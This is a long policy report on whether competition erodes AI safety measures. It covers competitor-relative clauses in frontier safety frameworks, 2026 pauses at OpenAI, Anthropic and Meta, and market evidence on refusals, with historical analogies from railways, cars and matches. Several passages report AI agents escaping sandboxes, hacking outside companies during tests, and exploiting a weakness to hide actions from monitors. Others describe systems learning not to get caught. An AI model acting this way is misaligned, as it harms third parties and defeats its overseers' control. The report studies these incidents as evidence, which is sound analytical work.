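OpenAI had written a similar exception ten months before Anthropic. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release could raise the risk to the world and limit how far its own safeguards could reduce that risk. Under the policy itself, the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done before adjusting its requirements. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

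These conditions limit how far a single company can lower its safeguards, but they may not stop a race to the bottom among several. Suppose one company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards and five others apply OpenAI's test. Each could reasonably conclude that relaxing its own safeguards adds little to the existing danger. If the first company later fixes its model, the other five will still have weaker safeguards than before, and one of them will have to be the first to restore them.

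Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider rivals' conduct when deciding whether to accept a risk, though its rules for doing so have no single clause of this kind. The company says some safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When it decides whether the risk of people misusing a model is acceptable, it may consider which other models are publicly available. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It may also accept a level of security because other developers protect similar models no better.

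Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also say they consider risk relative to competitors, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. The paper warns that companies may lack the information to judge whether a rival's safeguards are weaker. If OpenAI can't confirm that they are, its rules require it to keep its own safeguards. Anthropic, however, has made no promise to delay if it lacks clear evidence that it is ahead or that its competitors are careful.

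### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI interrupted its work at least four times in 2026. In the first case, it paused internal use of a model that could pursue a task through repeated attempts over a long period. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI published an account of the case in July.

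In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and four other services. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI said it wanted evidence from the smaller runs before starting the largest one, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

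OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also told reporters the measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. At the same briefing, Pachocki described "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, the same month Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Astra showed no sign that the August pause had put OpenAI behind its competitors, though it might have come out earlier without the pause.

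The September pause followed a smaller incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which OpenAI admits that the agents found unknown flaws in software it used, escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began.

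OpenAI's repairs may have been good, but outsiders hadn't checked all of them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier that year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups said they had not verified the fixes.

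On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The new version had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This looks like the most direct sacrifice of the four, because a company normally earns money from a model only after releasing it. But OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which gave customers something new to buy, and later released another Astra model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the sales it lost, which would be hard to calculate because some customers presumably bought Sol or kept using the existing Astra.

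### Delays at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's longest delay was to a finished model. In October, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record partly by pointing out that it had held back its Mythos model for four months, Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*. Anthropic had also lost sales by turning away companies under Chinese control. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, dates the Mythos delay from February to June and quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

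That is the closest a company came in the 2026 record to giving up a lead for safety. The sacrifice is only partial, because a company that withholds a finished model from customers can keep using it for its own research. A release delay therefore costs it revenue but may not slow its next model much.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during evaluations, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. The company then halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error. It described both steps in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Fable 5.1 still came out in September.

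In August, Meta said that a misconfigured cybersecurity test had given its Muse model access to the internet, and the model had hacked another company. In September, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. He may have been presenting the delay as proof that companies can handle such problems individually. Without Meta's original schedule, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was due to safety work and how much the model needed anyway.

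Anthropic announced its next delay on 30 November and said no incident had prompted it. Amodei said pretraining for the company's next model would start in January instead of November, at least six weeks later than planned, so that the company could make the model's weights (its parameters) harder to steal and improve its alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier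 model to address security*).

Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called the delays in launching models "costly" (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But smaller experiments continued during the training delay, and he expected them to make up part of the lost time (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)).

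Anthropic's third step may slow its research less than it seems to. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on more capable models, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to impose 60 to 90 days on every developer. During the wait, researchers can still use the previous model. If the new model would let them work 1.3 times as fast as they could without AI and the old one 1.2 times, they lose about one day of progress over the 14 days. If the new model would let them work twice as fast as without AI, they lose between five and six days. The rule therefore slows research most when a new model would speed it up most, which is also when the extra time for study is most valuable.

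Rivals kept releasing models in the weeks around the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's customers also got new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. If Anthropic loses ground because of the delay, the loss should appear when its next model is ready, some months into 2027.

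Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced the six-week delay, but the rise doesn't measure what the delay cost the company. Tech Trenches points out that the stock was joining a major index that day, which forced index funds to buy it. Investors also knew much of the news already, because Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed in October that the company was delaying pretraining for more than a month.

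### Real costs, but mostly short ones

This record could mean that companies will give up time or sales for safety without waiting for their rivals. It could also mean that they do so only briefly, after an incident, or when they are already ahead. Amodei said that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. "A six-week delay is very substantial", he wrote, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The table compares the delays of known length with a three-month lead.

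| Delay | Circumstances | Length | Share of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, release of Mythos | Safety concerns, while Anthropic believed it was ahead | About four months | 133% |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning for release, August | After its agents attacked other companies | Two weeks | 15% |
| OpenAI, frontier training, September | After a model gained internet access | 11 days | 12% |
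| Anthropic, pretraining, from November | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | At least 46% |

The two long delays are evidence that competition leaves developers some room to slow down. A company that expected to lose everything by falling slightly behind would not have held back Mythos for four months or postponed a training run by six weeks. Anthropic also did not present the second delay as something its policy required. The 2026 training delays were shorter than the three to six months Christiano had predicted for a subtle danger, even though developers had by then seen their models attack outside companies.

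OpenAI's four interruptions support the second reading. Each came after its models had misbehaved in real incidents or in tests. Once a company's agents are breaking out of its research systems, it has selfish reasons to stop, such as avoiding lawsuits, data theft and the loss of customers' trust. Such pauses are little evidence of whether a company would accept delays or lost sales to prevent a danger it hasn't yet seen. A system that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power would give its developers no incident to react to. Only Anthropic's November delay comes close to testing this, but it too followed misbehaviour, since Claude had hacked three organisations that summer.

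The second reading also fits the timing of the Mythos decision, since Amodei described a lead of several months. The sacrifice was still real, but the timing suggests that the company might have chosen differently if a rival had been one month behind, and its policy would now allow that choice.

All of these cases are delays or one-off repairs. A company can make up a six-week delay by hiring more people or buying more computing power, but those measures can't offset a technique that makes every model 30% more expensive than its rivals' models for years. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% overhead to the work it covers, so it is more direct evidence than any pause of whether companies will accept an ongoing expense. Companies that accept repeated pauses might still reject a permanent expense, or they might accept a modest one more readily than a pause because they can plan for it.

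### The safeguards that were never announced

Companies announce pauses but have little reason to announce the ones they decided against. Suppose one company considers five safeguards that would delay its releases or reduce its sales, quietly drops four and publicises the fifth, while another adopts all five and says nothing. The first company will look more careful in the public record. Counting announcements can't correct for this, because a dropped safeguard usually leaves no trace unless something goes wrong.

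Outsiders may learn of safety incidents late. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test of its cybersecurity abilities. Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. GovAI's point about thresholds suggests that a company's own records may also be misleading. If a finding of danger triggers an expensive safeguard, the company may interpret ambiguous test results as safe, and its records would then show no decision to skip the safeguard.

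Announced delays are hard to verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the day training starts. The author still believes that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is a fair reason to trust an announced delay, but it helps much less with dropped safeguards, since a company that skipped one to stay on schedule has no delay to report.

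## Whether customers and the public will pay for safer AI

A delayed model or a strict filter puts a company behind its competitors only if customers go elsewhere. The argument that developers will abandon alignment techniques with such drawbacks assumes that customers will leave because they prefer more capable or less restricted systems. Market data support this assumption for some kinds of safety and contradict it for others.

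### Products that refuse

The restrictions on OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 got in the way of some legitimate uses, and less restricted rivals attracted more users. But the products also differed in other ways, as Leike warned in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Stable Diffusion, for instance, was free to download. To isolate the effect of the restrictions, OpenAI would have had to sell the same product with and without them.

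Chatbot Arena comes closer to such a comparison. Visitors enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, so price and brand play no part. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a program on 3,500 hand-labelled answers to recognise refusals, then applied it to nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, and many of the rest were presumably ties. Refusals for lack of ability or information won 16% of the time, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Ethical refusals won 4% of the time against ordinary answers. Users were more forgiving when the request was clearly harmful or the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked.

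A model's overall win rate doesn't measure how many customers it loses, because refusals can be concentrated among a few users. If a filter refuses 0.05% of requests, as Anthropic's newest weapons filters did, and the win rate on those requests falls from 36% to 8%, the model's overall win rate falls by about 0.014 percentage points. For a biologist who has half of her requests refused, the win rate on her requests falls by 14 points.

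Developers can also reduce the annoyance without lifting the restriction. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Replies that gave general information but left out the actionable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The reason for the request made almost no difference to people's reactions.

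*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used data from the same site, by then renamed LMArena, to model how people choose between models that may refuse their requests. Proprietary models refused more requests than open-source ones but held larger market shares because their answers were better. Lower-quality open-source models competed mainly for the risky requests. These shares are modelled from people's votes, not sales, but they suggest that a strict company loses one part of the market and keeps most of it.

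### What business customers pay for

People often prefer an aligned model when alignment makes it more useful. In OpenAI's evaluations, they significantly preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even though GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Leike pointed out that this comparison doesn't account for content restrictions, which may make a model less useful.

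Anthropic has presented safety to businesses as a reason to buy. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure than its competitors. A survey by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third and OpenAI's at 25%. OpenAI disputes these figures, but data that the two companies gave their own investors also put Anthropic slightly ahead in API sales, with $3.1 billion against $2.9 billion.

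Claude's skill at programming is at least as good an explanation. The design company Figma chose it for a new product because of the code it wrote, and Microsoft adopted it for spreadsheets and presentations. Kate Jensen, who ran Anthropic's business in the Americas, said customers want a model that does what they asked. That is alignment in this report's sense, but only the part that a customer can check within a day. Two months later, Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that Anthropic makes commercial pressure "even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff we do". Both accounts can be true if reliability wins customers and other precautions only add expense.

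Developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace where they can send requests to many companies' models, have paid much more for slightly better models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models, whose parameters are kept private, processed about 80% of the tokens there between May and September 2025. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, about eight times the $0.23 average for open models, which reached about 90% of the closed models' performance.

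This suggests that losing ability would have hurt a company more than higher running costs. A safeguard that made a closed model 20% more expensive would have raised its price from $1.86 to $2.23, a small increase compared with the existing price gap. A safeguard that cut its performance by a tenth would have left it level with models at an eighth of the price.

Customers may not keep paying high prices. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories had 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, although their total use was still growing. That figure leaves out other companies' closed models, so it isn't fully comparable with the earlier share, but the fall is large. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that businesses pay high prices for critical tasks while hobbyists prefer cheap models. Some nearly free models attracted little use because developers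 didn't find them reliable enough.

Many customers don't have to choose a single supplier. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 US users and found that 43% deliberately used different assistants for different tasks. A customer whose virology question is refused can therefore ask another assistant and keep the subscription. The company that refused loses less business as a result, but its refusal also achieves less, since another model may answer.

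### When a refusal makes the news

In a February 2026 dispute, two kinds of buyer reacted in opposite ways to the same safeguards. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to loosen its limits on military use of Claude. OpenAI then made a deal that would effectively replace Claude in classified settings, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The loss of such a large customer over a supplier's restrictions fits the argument for competitive techniques.

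Many consumers instead dropped ChatGPT or started using Claude. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day. Claude's US downloads rose 37% one day and 51% the next, and it became the top iPhone app in the country. Its in-app revenue rose by at least a quarter on each of those days, so some of the new users were paying.

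The effect was small compared with the size of the market. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's, and its daily US users had fallen only 2% in a week. Claude was also rising before the dispute. 9to5Mac reports that it entered the App Store's top ten on 13 February, after a Super Bowl campaign about OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT.

The consumers who switched also gave up nothing by supporting this safeguard, because limiting what the military may do with Claude doesn't make it worse at everyday tasks. The episode is evidence that people will reward a company for restricting somebody else if the restriction gets into the news. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept a worse or more expensive assistant themselves.

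### What people tell pollsters

In surveys, most people favour caution. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation, 80% of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Only 9% preferred the alternative of developing AI as fast as possible even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% wanted to maintain the rules, as did 79% of Republicans.

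The wording matters because the question combines safety with data security, which protects respondents personally, and describes the downside as slower progress, which they would not pay for directly. In the same poll, 79% said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have wanted both the rules and a US lead.

Other polls found similar preferences. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% favoured rapid advances, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*. A University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025 found that majorities in both parties supported five proposals to regulate AI. Respondents supported the proposals even though they were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, which makes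 this a somewhat harder test than Gallup's question.

Many people use AI even though they don't trust it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The New Times reports that 70% thought regulation necessary and only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, but 66% used AI regularly. At least a fifth of respondents therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. In the US, Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on 3,152 adults, found that AI use had risen significantly in a year while trust remained low and largely unchanged.

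### Putting a price on it

In a choice experiment, Zou asked people to weigh safety against money by choosing between hypothetical AI plans. Each participant saw six pairs of plans and picked one plan or neither from each pair. The plans differed in monthly price, whether staff reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

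Zou then estimated how much each feature changed a plan's appeal and divided that by the effect of one dollar. For example, if human review lowered a plan's score by 0.56 and each extra dollar lowered it by 0.05 (both numbers are invented), people would value avoiding human review at 0.56/0.05 = $11.20 a month. Zou's actual estimate was also $11.20, the highest for any feature. It leaves out the cases in which participants rejected both plans, so it applies to people choosing between subscriptions. Only 32% of ChatGPT's users and 18% of Gemini's had a paid plan of any kind.

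Privacy also benefits the buyer directly. Zou's experiment didn't include protection against an AI-assisted attack on strangers or an AI system that seizes power, so the $11.20 can't be used to estimate what people would pay for that protection. Another of her findings probably does apply to AI safety. Nearly everyone was concerned about privacy, but whether they acted on it depended on whether they knew the company's policy, so a safeguard that customers have never heard of is unlikely to influence what they buy.

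Trust in a company may bring in customers without letting it charge more. Among Zou's respondents who ranked both companies' assistants, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, but 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant and 58% had ChatGPT. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay a monthly fee for AI agents, with an odds ratio of 1.52, which would raise a 50% chance to about 60%. Trust had no significant effect on how much they would pay. If customers won't pay extra, a company whose technique adds 30% to its costs would have to recover the increase by attracting more of them.

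### Safety that buyers cannot see

The evidence is easier to interpret if we separate safeguards by who benefits and what the buyer notices.

| What the developer provides | Who benefits | What the buyer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, accurate answers | The buyer | Better work, if the buyer checks it |
| Resistance to leaks and manipulation | The buyer and its own customers | Test results, or an incident |
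| Refusing to help with weapons | Mostly other people | Harmless requests that get refused |
| No hidden goals | Everyone | Nothing, until it matters |

The market rewards the first row best, but imperfectly. In the Melbourne study, 66% said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that users may prefer a wrong answer to a refusal, and that seeing a system decline some questions didn't make them consider its other answers more accurate. Training models on such preferences could teach them to guess.

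*How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes how fixing the visible faults in AI systems could mislead people about the hidden ones. In his scenario, early customer service systems give false information and insult customers. Companies train these faults away because they need a product they can sell, and some observers conclude that market pressure is enough to make AI safe. Later systems commit subtler offences, such as faking data or stealing money, and companies respond with the same kind of training. Incidents become rarer, but partly because the systems have learned not to get caught, which sales figures would not reveal.

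Buyers may also undervalue protection against the worst outcomes, even when they know about it. Andrews (2011), in *Study: Consumers Will Pay for Safer Food*, reports that American shoppers would pay more for verifiably safer food, but that the amount didn't rise in proportion to the severity of the illness. Safer food also protects the person who pays for it, while much of the benefit of safer AI may go to other people.

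Most of the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe goes to other people. Suppose a safeguard costs each of 100 million customers $20 a year, or $2 billion in total, and prevents $20 billion of expected harm spread evenly over 8 billion people. If the harm falls in proportion to the number of customers who pay, each customer's $20 prevents $200 of harm, but that customer's own share of the $200 is far less than a cent. A customer who thinks only of himself will buy the cheaper model. Even a rule that made all 100 million pay would leave him worse off, because he would pay $20 and receive $2.50 of the benefit. The other 7.9 billion people would gain from the rule and pay nothing. Gallup's respondents included many people who rarely or never use AI and so could support the rules at no cost to themselves.

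## Safer but costlier technologies in other industries

A rule can make everyone pay for a safeguard that few people would buy for themselves. Governments have made such rules in industries where a safer technology cost more than the one in use, including American railways, carmaking, match manufacturing and chemicals. Historians and official records describe what the firms did before any rule bound them and how long the safer technology then took to spread. These cases can't predict what an AI company will do, but we know how they ended, which we don't yet know about the events of 2026.

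### Couplers and brakes on American railways

In the 1880s, the crews of American freight trains did two jobs that often killed them. To join two cars, a trainman stood between them as they came together, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped a pin through it. To slow the train, he climbed along the roofs and turned a hand brake on each car, and sometimes fell off or hit a bridge. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) reports that in 1893 one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died. Coupling caused 44% of the casualties.

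Coupling and braking railway cars by hand both had a safer alternative. In 1873 Eli Janney patented a coupler that worked like two hooked hands, locking cars together when they met. George Westinghouse's air brake let the engineer stop every car from the locomotive. Railways soon put the brake on passenger trains but not on most freight trains. *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984) reports that 92% of passenger cars had automatic air brakes by 1889, compared with fewer than 8% of freight cars. In *Safety Appliances on the Railroads*, Lorenzo Coffin, who campaigned for the crews, recalled asking why men had to set the brakes from the roofs of freight cars when nobody did so on passenger cars.

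The same companies ran both kinds of train. One reason for the difference is that passengers were customers, and newspapers reported their deaths in lurid detail. Another is that passenger cars mostly stayed on their owner's tracks, while freight cars passed from one company's line to the next to avoid unloading and reloading the goods. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers reports that around 1890 many major railways had 17–45% of their cars on other companies' lines.

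A railway that fitted new couplers before other railways did lost much of the benefit, because railways exchanged cars. Suppose it equips all its cars, but 30% of them are away at any time and have been replaced by other companies' old cars. If cars meet at random, only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the couplings on its tracks join two new couplers. In the rest, its crews still have to handle a link and pin, and mixed pairs caused problems of their own. The railway has paid to equip all its cars but gets only about half the improvement. Nationally, if a tenth of all cars have the new coupler, about 1% of couplings join two of them. At 68% of cars the figure is 46%, and at 95% it is 90%. The railway economist Arthur Wellington wrote in 1887 that such a coupler would bring no real benefit until it was in "almost universal use".

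Air brakes had a similar drawback, because the compressed air runs through a pipe along the train and can't get past a car that has no pipe. Usselman found that several western railways, including the Union Pacific and the Santa Fe, put air brakes on their freight trains years before the rest. These railways crossed mountains, where brakes mattered more, and common ownership made it easier for them to act at the same time.

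Railways could cooperate when it was profitable. Glock (2024), in *Interchanging Parts*, describes how they agreed policies for exchanging cars and set up associations to organise and pay for the ones they shared. But the managers of the car fleets put off a decision on couplers for years. Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* (2006) reports that their association chose Janney's design as its standard in 1887, but only as a recommendation. In 1888, the company that owned the design gave up parts of a patent so that others could make compatible couplers. Even so, fewer than a tenth of the country's nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers that year.

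Estimates of the cost differed widely, and most came from people trying to stop the law. Lobbyists told Congress that couplers and brakes would cost $25–30 million, while a letter to members of the House put couplers alone at $75 a car, or $75 million. Either figure was far more than the accidents cost the companies. According to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, only about half of the families of workers killed on the job recovered anything, and a death cost a railway perhaps $200. At that price, the 310 coupling deaths of 1893 cost the industry $62,000, while 5% interest on the lowest estimate for the equipment would have been $1.25 million a year.

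This comparison leaves out injuries and the railways' gains. Aldrich notes that the equipment also raised productivity, and that railways had begun to install it after 1888 without a federal law. But Usselman cites an estimate that air brakes raised productivity much less than other improvements, such as steel rails, and his account of managers' letters from the time suggests that they were guessing how large the gain would be.

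In March 1893, Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, formally titled *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*. It gave railways until January 1898 to fit automatic couplers to all cars in interstate traffic and power brakes to enough cars for the engineer to control the train. The penalty was $100 per violation. An injured worker could no longer lose his case merely because he had known that the equipment was illegal and had kept working. The act also let a railway that had fitted its own brakes refuse cars from other lines that lacked compatible ones. The exchange of cars had discouraged railways from acting alone, but this clause made it a reason to keep up, because a company that fell behind could lose access to its neighbours' tracks.

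The railways missed the deadline. Many complained that the depression of the mid-1890s had left them unable to buy brakes, and by mid-1898 only 68% of cars had safety couplers. The railways obtained extensions until August 1900, 27 years after Janney's patent and seven years after Congress acted. *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes* gives the share of cars with automatic couplers as 99.3% by 1910.

McDonald reproduces a trade journal's figures for accidents during coupling and uncoupling. The last column is worked out from them.

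| Year | Trainmen | Killed | Injured | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 34.6 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 4,698 | 29.1 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 180 | 5,055 | 28.3 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 2,377 | 11.4 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 11.1 |

The largest one-year fall in the number of injuries came between 1893 and 1894, when the railways still had more than three years to comply. The depression probably explains much of it, since railways were moving less freight and employed 11% fewer trainmen. The 60% drop in the injury rate between 1899 and 1901, around the final deadline, is better evidence for the law, as the rate had barely changed since 1897. This also fits Wellington's remark that couplers would bring little benefit until nearly every car had one. Reporting was uneven, and the journal thought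 better reporting in later years hid part of the improvement.

Aldrich's death rates allow a comparison with Britain, where the Act didn't apply. Between 1889 and 1901, coupling deaths per thousand trainmen fell by 55% in America, from 1.73 to 0.78, and by 21% in Britain, from 0.94 to 0.74. American deaths from falling off cars or striking overhead obstructions fell by more than a third. The new equipment made the two dangerous jobs safer, but the American death rate from all other causes, such as collisions, rose from 3.54 to 4.54, so the overall rate fell by only 14%.

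### Seat belts and air bags

Safety equipment in a car mainly protects the buyer and the buyer's family, so one might expect buyers to ask for it. Ford tested this with its 1956 models. Every car came with a recessed steering wheel, stronger door latches and a mirror that swivelled away when hit. According to *1956 Ford & Meteor Brochures Facts Stats Archives*, buyers could add a single seat belt for $5, padding for the dashboard and sun visors for $18, or the padding and two front belts for $27. The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design* gives a price of $9 for belts, which matches the difference between the two packages. The $27 package added a little over 1% to the price of a car that cost around $2,000.

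Ford heavily advertised the safety features of its 1956 cars, but its sales didn't rise. The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* notes that many people in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell." Car historians have often called the campaign a disaster that drove customers away. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* finds little evidence of that, because Ford neither gained nor lost ground against its main rival, Chevrolet.

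If safety features merely fail to attract buyers, a company has no commercial reason to add them. But the argument that competition will make AI developers abandon safeguards requires that safeguards drive buyers away. The evidence from 1956 suggests that Ford's standard safety features didn't do this. It is a weak test, though, because drivers hardly noticed a stronger door latch, and those who disliked seat belts could choose not to order them.

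In the mid-1970s, General Motors sold air bags as an option on some of its larger cars for a few hundred dollars. About 10,000 buyers took them, far fewer than the company had planned for, and it withdrew the option. Low sales also made each air bag more expensive to produce. If designing and tooling for a new part costs $50 million (an invented figure), that is $5,000 a car when 10,000 people buy it and $50 a car when a million do. A manufacturer that offers such a part alone has to persuade people to buy it at a price that reflects small volumes, whereas a rule requiring it in every car gives all manufacturers the larger volume at once.

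US regulators wrote car safety rules slowly and with setbacks. New cars had to have seat belts from 1968, but most people didn't wear them. For the 1974 models, regulators led manufacturers to fit a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress ended the requirement within the year. The requirement had kept manufacturers from losing customers to rivals without the device, but it couldn't survive the opposition of voters who disliked using it.

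Regulators then spent more than a decade announcing, postponing and withdrawing a requirement for protection that works without any action by the driver. The Supreme Court rejected the withdrawal in 1983, and manufacturers began to comply with a new version of the rule in their 1987 models, using either air bags or automatic belts. In 1991 Congress chose air bags and required them in all new cars by the 1998 model year, about 25 years after the first ones went on sale.

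Buyers had changed their minds before then. In the late 1980s, Chrysler began to make driver's air bags standard on its American-built cars and advertised them, though the rule also allowed automatic belts. If it had misjudged its customers, it would soon have gone back to belts. Buyers in 1990 knew much more about what air bags did than buyers in 1975, and they didn't have to order one specially or pay a separate price for it. So General Motors' 10,000 sales were a poor guide to what people would accept fifteen years later. Present surveys of what people will pay for safer AI may also be a poor guide to what they will accept later.

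Foreign competition posed little difficulty in this case because the American rules covered every new car sold in the country, wherever it was built. Importers could not undercut American carmakers by leaving out the required equipment.

### White phosphorus matches

In the nineteenth century, the cheapest matches had white phosphorus in their heads and lit when struck on almost any rough surface. The fumes poisoned the workers who made the matches. Many developed phossy jaw, losing teeth and then parts of the jawbone, and some died. Buyers were in much less danger.

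Match manufacturers had safer materials long before they gave up white phosphorus. Safety matches, with red phosphorus on the box, were on sale by the 1850s, but they cost more and lit only on the box. In 1898 French chemists found a way to make strike-anywhere matches with phosphorus sesquisulfide, which isn't poisonous in the way white phosphorus is. A few producers tried to appeal to customers on ethical grounds. The Salvation Army opened a London factory in 1891 that used no white phosphorus and paid better wages, but its matches cost more and it stopped making them after about ten years.

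In the United States, people disputed whether the harm existed at all. Alice Hamilton, a doctor who studied industrial diseases, had heard from medical men that American factories were too clean for phossy jaw to occur. In Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017), she recalls that John Andrews, who worked for an association that lobbied for labour laws, then showed her his report of more than 150 cases in American match factories. Without factory-by-factory inspections, manufacturers could have kept saying that the American industry was safe.

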